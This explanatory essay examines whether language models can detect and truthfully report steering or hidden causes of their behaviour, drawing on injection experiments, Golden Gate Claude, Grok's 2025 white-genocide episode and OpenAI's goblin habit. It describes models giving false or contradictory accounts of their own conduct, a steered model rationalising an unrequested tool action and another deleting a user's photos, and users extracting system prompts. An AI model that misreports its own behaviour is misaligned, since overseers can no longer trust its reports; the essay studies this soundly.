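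They also split ordinary concept vectors into a part made of these word directions and a remainder. The word part contained only about 6–7% of the vector's variance, but when scaled to the same size as the pure word directions, it produced reports nearly as often. The remainder produced few reports, even at several times the strength. So a concept can be strongly present in a model's activations but mostly in a form the model cannot put into words.

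This is the most recent result here on a Claude model. In the example, the researchers prefilled a statement that the model had detected a thought and looked at which word came next. Without an injection, the most likely word was "elephant". The experiment tests whether Sonnet 4.5 can name a concept once it is committed to naming one. It doesn't measure how often the model would detect an injection unaided, so it doesn't update Lindsey's 20%.

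### Can a model detect steering that has already stopped?

In Lindsey's experiment the injection continues while the model answers, so it can directly disturb the answer. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed this possibility in *Latent Introspection*. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose words they had fixed in advance. Then they turned the steering off and asked the model whether they had injected a concept. The injection could still affect the answer, because a language model caches its results from earlier tokens and reuses them when it processes later ones. The cache held the only trace of the injection, since the text was the same with or without it.

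At first the model seemed to detect nothing. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how information could travel through the cache and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations of intermediate layers into word probabilities and found a strong "yes" signal that peaked around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then weakened sharply just before the output. Someone who read only the replies would have concluded that the model had no information about the injection.

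All but one of the controls support detection. The injection shifted answers to questions with obvious answers by less than 0.2 percentage points, and random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. But on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the injection made "yes" up to 25.8 points more likely. Steering may therefore affect uncertain answers in general, probably including the model's answers about its own activations.

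The model also chose the right concept from a list of nine much more often than chance, though it never identified "cats" or "bread". This seems to conflict with the view that models detect an injection but not its content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a concept may remain more probable after the steering stops, which would help the model pick it from a list without recognizing what happened. The existing results do not show which explanation is right.

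The detection rate varied so much with the prompt that it is hard to give a single figure. A vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient worked well even without a document, and it worked best, at 84% accuracy, after meaningless filler text. On Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document instead reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept into the Qwen model's activations but sometimes told the model, falsely, that they had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept. It detected the change about as well as when they described the injection correctly. The model apparently could not tell what kind of change had occurred. A model in Golden Gate Claude's position might therefore notice an abnormality and still accept a wrong account of its cause.

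### A state that changes behaviour but goes unreported

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026), Ferrara reported a largely negative result. He took a direction that other researchers had found by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states, and added it to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B while they answered neutral questions. Afterwards he asked the models whether anything had changed and offered pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing as answers. The experiment does not show that the models felt pain.

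Ferrara's main control distinguishes detecting the injected concept from inferring it by reading the answer. In one condition, the model processed its steered answer again with the vector applied. In the other, it processed the same text with no vector. Because the text is identical, any extra accuracy in the first condition must come from the activations.

The models almost never named pain. In 35 of 36 combinations of model version, wording and strength, the smaller models never did. In the remaining one, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B never named it in 2,880 steered trials. Keeping the vector on during the question and answer raised the rate to at most 1.9%, at about the strength the original researchers had used.

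The activations just before the report still contained the information, and a simple classifier reading them could tell pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy. After a little extra training, the 7- and 8-billion-weight models reported the state correctly on every new task. The direction also strongly affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials under the pain direction and in 16–29% under the sadness direction.

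Part of the problem could be that "pain" isn't the best name for the state. When Ferrara had steered models complete the phrase "I feel", the pain direction produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but never a word for physical pain. But a poor label can't explain why the models so often reported no change. In all 17,640 of its main reports, the unmodified Qwen2.5-32B answered that nothing had changed.

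The format of the question may also have lowered the rates. Ferrara's main test required a structured answer, and Macar and colleagues found that a rigid format suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B, though not in the larger Qwen3-235B. Ferrara also tried free descriptions and direct measurements of the answer probabilities. These picked up traces of some other states, such as joy and calm, but no reports of pain or sadness beyond what could be inferred from the text. His models were much smaller than the two in Lederman and Mahowald's study, so the result doesn't contradict Lindsey's finding about Opus 4.1. It shows that changing a model's activations can strongly affect its behavior without any sign of the change in its self-reports.

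## Why does a steered model give false reasons for what it says?

A steered model probably gives false reasons because it constructs its explanation when someone asks for one. It works from the conversation and a general knowledge of what counts as a good reason, and neither contains information about the steering. Experiments on later models suggest that steering can also lead a model to treat a remark as one it had intended.

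In the conversation that riceissa posted, Golden Gate Claude attributed its mentions of the bridge to its job of describing landmarks, to the bridge's fame and to a decision to be whimsical. A person might give any of these reasons for bringing up a bridge, and the model could have written all of them without any information about its activations.

### A false explanation without steering

Unsteered models also misdescribe their own workings. In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They asked for a one-word answer, so the model could not write out the steps.

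They found two parallel routes. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other handles only the last digits. In it, a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. Later features combine the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but it did not appear in the trace.

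The researchers think the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to add by developing whatever internal computation gives the right answer. Nothing in this process forces the explanation to match the computation.

The model's account is partly right, since it does handle the last digits separately. The trace also shows only part of the computation. But the researchers had some evidence that the features they found affect the model's output. The 6-and-9 feature was also active in a text where Haiku had to predict the year of a journal article. When they replaced it with a feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the trace implied.

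Golden Gate Claude's false reasons may therefore have had little to do with the clamp. The clamp made the model's behaviour strange, but the model may have explained that behaviour the same way Haiku explained its sum.

### The "bread" experiment

Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* includes an experiment in which a model judges whether it meant to say something. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, and asked what word came to mind. He then prefilled the reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 typically apologised and correctly called it an accident, since Lindsey had chosen the word.

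Anyone can see that bread has nothing to do with a crooked painting, so the apology alone is not evidence of introspection. The model could reread the sentence and work out afresh what it would have said, or it could use a prediction it had computed earlier. A model already predicts its reply while processing a request, and its later computations can draw on the stored results. Lindsey calls this prediction the model's "intention", because the software normally picks Claude's words from Claude's own predictions.

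To find out whether the model uses these stored results, Lindsey changed them without changing the text. He injected the concept of bread into the activations on the tokens of the painting sentence, before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 then accepted "bread" as intentional. It said it had been thinking of a short story in which the word came after the line about the painting. No such story appeared in the conversation. Later in the reply, the model backed away from this bizarre explanation. In another example, it gave a more plausible reason and stuck to it.

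Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, at several strengths and at layers throughout the model. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply disowned the word, and Lindsey called the share of replies that did so the "apology rate". He plotted this rate for each layer and strength but gave no single figure comparable to the 20% for detecting injected concepts. The rate fell significantly within a limited range of layers, with the largest drop slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1.

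Several controls narrow down the explanation:

- **A different word.** Lindsey also injected a random concept that did not match the prefilled word. When he compared models, he measured the fall in apologies against this condition or against no injection, whichever had fewer apologies. A general disturbance from steering therefore can't account for the fall.
- **A later injection.** Injecting the matching concept into the question "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" had no similar effect. The concept had to be present before the word, so the result was not just a push towards answering yes while the model was thinking about bread.
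- **Copying the sentence.** A strong injection might make the model misread the sentence as being about bread, and "bread" would then be a sensible answer. Lindsey therefore measured whether the model could still copy the sentence out. In a related test with the same sentences, Opus 4.1 could do this at moderate strengths while also naming the injected word.

The text was the same in every condition, so the model's judgment must have depended partly on its earlier activations. These controls don't show exactly what the model uses. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities, from the raw text to a fully formed plan for the reply, and the injection may have changed something in between.

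The model's claim that it meant to say the word had a basis in its activations, although Lindsey had put it there. The short story it gave as its reason had no known basis. So a model can have some access to its internal states and still invent the reason it gives. Here the access made the answer less accurate, because a model that relied only on the text would have kept calling the word an accident.

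The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, although many other Claude models showed it to some degree. These comparisons use each model's best layer and strength, so they too are best cases. The layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts in Opus 4.1 did not work here. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms, so success at one is little evidence of success at the other.

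### When does a model decide what it meant?

A later study of an open-weight model suggests that the decision comes only when someone asks. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) told Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then report whether anyone had prefilled the start of its answer. They paired open-ended requests, such as thinking of a food and explaining why the model found it interesting, with specific ones, such as describing haggis.

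Llama largely settles on a topic before it writes its first word. When the researchers gave it each open request 50 times, it chose from far fewer topics than the version without chatbot training. If they prefilled the start of its answer with "Haggis is", those words usually conflicted with the topic it would have chosen. In the five subject areas where the model reliably detected short prefills, it gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone had prefilled the answer.

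They then left the text alone and replaced the model's cached results for "Think of a food" with those for the haggis request, so that the stored request matched the prefilled answer. The probability that the model would report a prefill dropped below 0.01 in four of the areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The reverse swap could make the model report a prefill that had never happened. The model answered the open request freely, and the researchers then replaced the stored request with one for a different topic. This worked in all eight subject areas, though not at every moment they tried.

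The swaps worked even when the researchers made them after Llama had finished its answer, just before it began to assess that answer. Llama therefore compared the answer with the stored request when it had to give a verdict, rather than recalling a judgement it had made while writing. Changing the stored request could reverse its verdict on the same answer. The requests were very simple, so long conversations may work differently.

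The wording of the question also matters. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of asking Claude Opus 4.5 about prefilled text. In every condition tested, the model detected fewer prefills when asked only whether it had written every word of its earlier turns than when the question mentioned prefill attacks. Rice never suggested to Golden Gate Claude that someone might have interfered with it. The question "Why are you obsessed?" called for a reason, and the model gave one.

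### Does this explain Golden Gate Claude's denials?

Claude 3 Sonnet may have given some of its false reasons because it mistook remarks caused by the clamp for its own. The clamp also acted on the user's questions, so the information the model had stored before it wrote about the bridge would already have contained a strong bridge signal. If the model compared its remarks with that information, the bridge would have matched, and the model might have treated the remarks as its own.

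This would fit the model's claim that it had "decided to be whimsical", which resembles Opus 4.1's story about the painting. Both replies claim an intention and add a reason that nothing in the conversation supports. It would also fit the model's denial that it was fixated, because a bridge that was present from the start wouldn't seem like an intrusion.

But the idea doesn't explain other statements well. If the model took its bridge remarks as intended, it should have admitted to them and defended them, but Golden Gate Claude sometimes denied making them. After its last defeat in Rice's game, it wrote that it could not resist mentioning the bridge, which is closer to disowning the remark than to claiming it as intended.

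The experiments also differ in ways that could matter. Lindsey injected a concept into one sentence and left the model's answer unsteered, whereas the clamp was still active while Golden Gate Claude explained itself. Lindsey's clearest results came from Opus 4 and 4.1, which are much newer than Golden Gate Claude. The study also included Claude 3 Sonnet, but without the bridge clamp.

This explanation rests on evidence from other models, and nobody tested it on Golden Gate Claude before Anthropic took the model offline. I think it is more plausible as an account of why the model claimed to be whimsical than of why it denied text that was plainly there.

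Even if the model had detected something unusual, it might not have identified what it was. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) extended Lindsey's detection test with trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, without altering its activations directly. Four open models often reported these trials as injections, even when the researchers had told them to distinguish the two. A model that detected something unusual but couldn't identify it would have to draw the rest of its explanation from another source.

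### Reasons that support a steered decision

Some models write out their reasoning before they act, which might seem to make them more likely to state the true cause. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) steered two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, while the models decided whether to use a software tool. To find the steering vector, the researchers recorded activations just before the first word of reasoning. They took the average for cases in which the model went on to use a tool and subtracted the average for cases in which it did not.

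At the highest strengths, steering the models towards using a tool reversed their decision in 21% to 79% of test cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Vectors of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

In one case, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark", and the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, the model reasoned that it had no way to play music and told the user so. With steering, it again noticed that the tool only changed the volume. It then reasoned that the user might want to hear the song and that the available function was the volume control, and concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

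Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered replies. Their categories included inventing facts or user intentions to support an action, and acknowledging an obstacle but dismissing it for a weak reason, as Qwen did with the volume control. Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning often justifies the changed decision rather than resisting it.

They see this as evidence that the models decide first and reason afterwards. A simple classifier could predict the decision from activations before any reasoning appeared, scoring above 0.9 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. But the steering stayed on while the models wrote their reasoning, so it could have influenced the reasoning directly, as well as the decision.

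Steering may cause some false statements simply by impairing the model. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), models steered to a wrong answer produced confabulated reasoning or reasoning that did not support the answer. As the steering got stronger, hallucination made up a growing share of the errors, which is consistent with a general decline in the models' ability to reason. When Golden Gate Claude contradicted itself about whether its first reply had mentioned the bridge, it may have been failing to keep a sentence consistent rather than defending itself.

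### People who could not see the cause

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people, using situations where the experimenter knows something about the cause that the person does not. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) is the best-known collection of such cases.

In one of their studies, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, so position must have influenced many of them. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked about it directly.

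Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such situations use common beliefs about why people choose things to come up with a likely-sounding cause, rather than observing the actual cause of their choice. One piece of evidence is that outsiders who only heard a description of a situation often gave the same explanations as the people who had been in it. Similarly, any reader of the conversation could have suggested the reasons Golden Gate Claude gave.

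The second case is closer to steering because the cause was an electric current. *Electric Current Stimulates Laughter* (Fried et al., 1998) describes a 16-year-old girl whose doctors were mapping her brain before epilepsy surgery. When they stimulated a small area in the left front of her brain, low currents made her smile and higher ones made her laugh. Each time they asked why, she gave a different reason, depending on what she was doing. While naming pictures, she might say that the horse in the picture was funny. At other times she said it was the paragraph she was reading or the people standing in the room.

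Golden Gate Claude's mistake had the same structure as the girl's. She could not observe that the current caused her laughter, and the model could not learn about the clamp from the conversation. When asked for a reason, each gave a plausible one instead of the real one.

The comparison holds less well for what they were explaining. The girl reported amusement along with the laughter, so "the horse is funny" may have been a true description of how the horse seemed to her, even though she was wrong about why. Similarly, the last pair of stockings may really have looked better to the shoppers because it came last. There is no comparable evidence that Golden Gate Claude found the bridge fascinating in any sense beyond writing about it. The model also denied having written words that were still in its input, whereas the shoppers did not deny having chosen a pair and the girl did not deny having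 laughed.

People and models can also be expected to give similar explanations even if quite different processes produce them, because language models learn from text in which people explain themselves. A model can therefore reproduce the form of a human explanation without the process that produced it in the person. For example, someone who writes that they carried the 1 has usually done so. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to give that explanation and to get the right sum, but it adds in a different way.

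## What happened when deployed chatbots fixated on a topic and the cause came out later?

Two companies have since had to explain fixations they hadn't announced. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed a change to Grok's system prompt. From late 2025 OpenAI's models mentioned goblins unusually often, and OpenAI traced the habit to a reward it had used in training. Grok's behaviour looked so much like Golden Gate Claude's that one observer was sure someone had amplified a feature. But a model can read its system prompt, and some of Grok's explanations came much closer to the stated cause than Golden Gate Claude's did.

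### Baseball salaries, a kitten and South Africa

People on Musk's social network X can ask Grok a question by tagging it in a post. On 14 May 2025, many of them got an answer about South Africa. Grok kept raising the claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are being killed in a racially motivated campaign. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, called the claim unfounded, because police data suggest that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that theft is usually the motive.

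When a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered and then added a paragraph about white genocide. When another asked whether some figures for a baseball player's pay were accurate, Grok ignored the question. The Associated Press interviewed the computer scientist Jen Golbeck for a report in Newsday (2025). She had sent Grok a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?", and its answer began with the claim of white genocide. SiliconANGLE (2025) described a similar reply to a video of a kitten playing with water, and noted that Grok went off topic under some posts but not others.

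The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI first commented publicly late on Thursday, in a statement that VentureBeat printed in full. The company said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's code review. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its checks on changes and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

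In its statement, the company didn't include the altered wording or say who had changed it. Outsiders therefore have to take the company's word for the cause, as they do with Anthropic's clamp, but with less detail. The explanation is still likely, because a prompt edit can take effect at once and is easy to reverse, which fits the sudden start and quick end.

xAI had had a similar problem three months earlier. According to Fortune (2025), the company let users see Grok's system prompt, and in February they found a line in it telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that the line was real and said an employee had added it without asking anyone.

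However, published prompts don't always show which instructions a chatbot was using. In July 2025 xAI partly blamed a line in Grok's system prompt for a run of antisemitic replies, and Willison pointed out that this line was missing from the company's published prompt history.

### Grok's explanations of itself

Grok gave several explanations over about two days, and they contradict one another.

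On Wednesday, Grok's replies sometimes mentioned an instruction. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) describes a user asking whether the politician Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation. Grok wrote an equivocal paragraph about Kennedy, switched to South Africa and then stated, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real". The user hadn't asked about its instructions, so Grok wasn't simply agreeing with an accusation.

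Grok gave a more hesitant answer when CNBC asked whether someone had programmed it to discuss the subject. It said it appeared to have been instructed, and cited posts by X users and news coverage of its own behaviour, according to CNBC's report, carried by NBC DFW as *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025). It suggested "a deliberate adjustment in my programming or training data" and named Musk's influence as the likely source.

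Other replies gave no outside cause. Grok told CNN that the root of the problem seemed to be its "failure to pivot away from the incorrect topic once I introduced it", which describes the behaviour without explaining it. Quartz quoted a reply in which Grok admitted it had been off topic and promised to "work on staying relevant". Golden Gate Claude made similar promises and broke them. Grok's promise could not have done much either, because it did not change the prompt that would accompany the next user's question.

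By Thursday morning, Grok was telling CNBC that it "wasn't programmed" to promote white genocide or similar conspiracies. But when Nolan and Smith asked it about the HBO reply, it wrote a long apology that blamed an explicit instruction from "my creators at xAI". It added that the instruction had conflicted with its design, that someone had since adjusted it, and that many of the replies were gone. In another reply after the incident, Grok denied that xAI had given it such an instruction and blamed an over-weighted part of its training data.

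After xAI published its statement, Grok's explanation changed again. It wrote that "some rogue employee" had altered its prompts without permission on 14 May, and that it had only been following the script.

### Was Grok reading its instructions or the news?

If xAI's account is right, Grok's statement "I'm instructed" was close to the truth. Grok could have read the instruction in its own prompt, or it could have picked up the idea from people on X who were already accusing xAI of tampering, since it could draw on posts and news reports. In the replies that users saved, Golden Gate Claude never looked up coverage of itself.

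The Kennedy reply is the one most likely to have come from Grok reading its prompt, because it states the instruction flatly, in the present tense, without citing anyone. The answer to CNBC looks more like an inference from other people's posts, because it hedges, lists its evidence and leaves open whether the change was to the programming or the training data. A model that could see the instruction in its prompt would have had little reason to be unsure about that. CNBC got similar answers through several accounts, so the reply was not just a product of random word choice, but Grok could have been drawing on the same posts each time.

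The "rogue employee" reply repeats the date, the lack of permission, the violation of xAI's values and the new monitoring team from the company's statement, so it adds no evidence.

Thursday's denial is harder to judge. A language model doesn't remember its other conversations unless the software around it supplies them. If xAI had already restored the old prompt, Grok had no instruction about South Africa in its input that morning. Its denial would then have been correct about its current prompt but wrong about what had happened the day before.

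Some users tried to get the exact wording of Grok's instructions. Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* describes an exchange shared by Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor, in which Grok recited what it called its "verbatim" system prompt. The recited text included instructions to treat white genocide as real and to make sure its answers reflected this "even if the query is unrelated". Tufekci warned that Grok might have made this up.

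There are reasons to think Grok made up at least part of its account. It gave the day on which the text had been added, which a system prompt doesn't normally record. The text it recited also describes the strange behaviour very neatly, which could mean that the instruction was real or that the model worked backwards from the complaints.

Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, took the second view. He thought Grok had pieced together the wording from the available evidence and was roughly right about what happened. In his reconstruction, the instruction went to a separate system that searches the web and X and writes a "Post Analysis", which the software then inserts into Grok's input. Several of Grok's replies had mentioned such an analysis. If Fraser was right, Grok could read an analysis full of references to white genocide but not the instruction that had produced it, and someone who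 asked for Grok's system prompt would have found nothing unusual.

xAI's statement refers to the response bot's own prompt, which fits a simple edit better than Fraser's version. It is too vague to rule his version out.

Either way, Grok's input probably contained text about South Africa that users could not see. This may explain its answer to Golbeck's dog photo. She asked "is this true?" about a photo that contained no claim, so Grok may have taken "this" to mean a claim in the hidden text.

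The hidden text also made Grok's self-reports potentially more useful than Golden Gate Claude's, because Grok could repeat information about the cause that its users didn't have. Golden Gate Claude's users could already read almost everything the model could. Repeating the hidden text would not be introspection, since the information was in the text.

Reading the instruction would not have told Grok everything about its behaviour, either. In its apology to Nolan and Smith, Grok claimed that the instruction "overrode my usual process of focusing on relevance", but nobody has published evidence that this happened inside the model. Golbeck thought that someone had meant Grok to give a set answer about South Africa and had mistakenly made it come up far too often. According to the text Grok recited to Tufekci, the irrelevance was deliberate. Outsiders can't tell which is right without the real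 wording, so even a correct report of an instruction doesn't explain why Grok brought up South Africa where it was irrelevant.

It is also unclear whether Grok obeyed the order it described. Many of its replies stayed sceptical. In the reply about HBO, it wrote that courts and experts attribute the attacks to general crime, and in the one about the kitten, it wrote that the claim lacked credible evidence. Grok attributed this to a conflict between the order and its design, and the prompts that xAI published afterwards do include an instruction to be extremely sceptical. Conflicting instructions could well produce such hedged answers, but Grok could also have invented the conflict to explain why its answers did not match the order it described.

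### The observer who recognised Golden Gate Claude

On the day of the incident, Tim Kellogg posted on Bluesky that he was glad to see "Golden Gate Claude style feature boosting in the wild", but appalled by its use in politics. Hours later he wrote that there was "no other reasonable explanation" for how obsessed Grok was, and he called its behaviour almost identical to Golden Gate Claude's. In his account, someone had used a dataset about white genocide to find the patterns of neurons that represent the topic and then boosted them. He thought a company could do this in a day or two.

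Kellogg was right that Grok resembled Golden Gate Claude. Both models returned to one topic whatever the question, and both sometimes forced it into material where it didn't belong. In one of his examples, Grok read a treasure-hunt riddle as an allusion to "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song, much as Golden Gate Claude could turn a recipe into a discussion of the bridge.

His mistake was to conclude that only one cause could produce such behaviour. How likely a cause is depends on how common it is as well as how often it produces the behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies change a chatbot's prompt 20 times for every time they amplify a feature in a public product, and that amplifying a feature is three times as likely to produce replies like Grok's. If these are the only two candidates, the odds are 20 to 3 in favour of a prompt change, and the chance that someone amplified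 a feature is about 13%. The February incident was a reason to expect a prompt change at xAI in particular.

The replies also contained clues to the cause. Golbeck noticed that the replies made nearly identical points, although chatbot output usually varies, and concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response. This was closer to xAI's eventual explanation than Kellogg's theory was. The HBO answer began with a normal reply and raised the topic in a separate paragraph, whereas Golden Gate Claude tended to work the bridge into the task itself. The prompted and steered models in dlouapre's Eiffel Tower experiment differed in a similar way.

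These clues were too weak to identify the cause. The riddle reply blended the topic into the task, and a well-tuned clamp might produce tidy paragraphs. Grok's statement that it was under instruction was better evidence for a prompt, but it still needed support from elsewhere because Grok also wrote that no such instruction existed.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's models had a milder habit. They put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors but didn't change the subject to goblins. One user quoted by Futurism complained that the model kept calling software bugs "goblins" and "gremlins".

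OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a check of the model's verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A single goblin in an answer looked harmless, so the habit became clear only from counts over many conversations. OpenAI did not find the cause until the numbers rose again with GPT-5.4.

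The first clue was that ChatGPT's mentions of goblins were concentrated in one of the personalities users could choose. This personality, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy prompt alone could have explained this, but not why the habit was growing from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore looked at reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well. Using Codex, its coding agent, the company compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher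 scores to answers with those words, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but over the course of training, the rate of goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The researchers concluded that the habit had spread from answers given with the prompt to answers given without it. They also describe a loop that could have strengthened the habit, in which some of the model's answers that mention goblins become examples for later fine-tuning, and the next model mentions goblins more readily. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

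This is good evidence, and far more detailed than xAI's. Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks lead to more goblin mentions and also happen to earn higher rewards. The evidence is weakest on the spread beyond Nerdy, because some other part of training could have raised the rate in both settings. Training a second model without the Nerdy reward would be a more direct test, but OpenAI doesn't report one. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell when the company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but this shows the effect of removing the personality from use, not of the reward during training.

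OpenAI's explanation isn't based on anything the models wrote about their own motives. Codex helped investigate by comparing other outputs, not by explaining its own behaviour, and people could check its work against the data.

If someone had asked a model why it kept mentioning creatures, it probably couldn't have given the right answer, because the reward didn't appear in the text of an ordinary conversation. A model with the Nerdy personality could have pointed to its prompt, which asked for playfulness, and been partly right. But the parts of the prompt that OpenAI published don't mention creatures, and GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

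GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin mentions, so the company added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes the instruction, which bans talk of goblins, gremlins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are unambiguously relevant to the user's request. A model that had read this could reasonably guess that it was prone to mentioning goblins, but it could not learn from the ban that a reward for nerdiness was responsible.

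Now that OpenAI has published its findings, a model with web search could name the correct cause by finding the company's page. Its answer would be accurate for the same reason as Grok's remark about a rogue employee, and would be no better evidence that the model had detected anything about itself.

| Case | Cause | Could the model read the cause as text? | What the model said about it | How people established the cause |
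|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude, May 2024 | A clamp on one feature | No, apart from a vague notice that it may not have seen | Denials and false reasons, then that it could not resist | Anthropic made the change and announced it |
| Grok, May 2025 | A change to the system prompt | Probably, while the change was in place | That it had an instruction, that it had none, and several other explanations | xAI investigated and issued a statement, without the altered wording |
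| OpenAI's models, from late 2025 | A reward in training that favoured creature metaphors | No, until OpenAI published its findings | Nothing that OpenAI used as evidence | OpenAI compared personalities, reward scores and mention rates during training |

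## How can a known cause be used to test a model's self-reports?

xAI and OpenAI had to look for causes after their chatbots had already misbehaved. A researcher can instead plant a cause in a model, ask the model about itself, and compare its answers with what is known to be true. Golden Gate Claude came close to being a test of this kind, although Anthropic built it as a demonstration.

### What a full test needs

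A complete test has four steps:

1. Change the model in a known way, for example with a clamp, a hidden instruction or extra training.
2. Confirm from the model's behaviour that the change worked.
3. Put the same questions, in the same words, to the changed model and to a copy without the change.
4. Compare both sets of answers with the known cause.

Anthropic took the first two steps in May 2024. Users improvised the third, but they had no unaltered copy of the model to question under the same conditions.

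Researchers need more than one control to test a model's reports about an obsession. Asking an ordinary model about the altered model's replies shows what reports the text alone can produce. Researchers also need to question the altered model before it has written about the bridge, to see what the clamp can produce without that text. They should also falsely accuse both models of some obsessions.

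### How much is a report worth?

A report is evidence for a state only if the model is more likely to give it when the state is present than when it is absent. A ratio measures the difference:

$$\text{evidence ratio} = \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{state present})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{state absent})}$$

Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds of the state before the report by this ratio gives the odds after it. If the ratio is 1, the report leaves the odds unchanged, even if it sounds sincere.

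Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model apologises after 98% of true accusations of going off topic and after 95% of false ones. The ratio is 98/95, or about 1.03, so an apology should raise a reader's estimate that the model went off topic from 50% to only about 51%. If the model apologised after only 2% of false accusations, the ratio would be 49, and the same apology would raise the estimate from 50% to 98%. The reader can't tell from the wording of the apology which kind of model wrote it. Issa Rice's accusations against Golden Gate Claude were all true, so we can't estimate from his transcript how often it would apologise after false ones.

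Suppose a second model sometimes reports that something is pushing its answers. It does this in 20% of conversations in which someone is steering it and in 0.1% of the rest (these numbers are also invented). The report is therefore 200 times as likely when someone is steering the model. If one conversation in 100 involves steering, a report raises the odds of steering from 1:99 to 200:99, a probability of about 67%. This model misses most cases of steering, but people should take its rare reports seriously.

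The model's silence is much weaker evidence than a report. The model stays silent in 80% of steered conversations and 99.9% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 0.8. Silence would therefore lower the estimated probability of steering only from 50% to 44%.

Measuring the false-alarm rate is the hard part in practice. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named about 20% of injected concepts at its best setting, with no false alarms in 100 control trials. With so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%, which would make the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate only about 7. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would need about 3,000 control trials with no false alarms.

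The ratio also depends on the prompt. Figures from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues for one Qwen model give a ratio of about 1.5 when they just asked about an injection (0.3% against 0.2%) and about 50 when they first gave the model a document explaining how it might detect one (39.9% against 0.8%). A ratio measured with one prompt may therefore be badly wrong for another.

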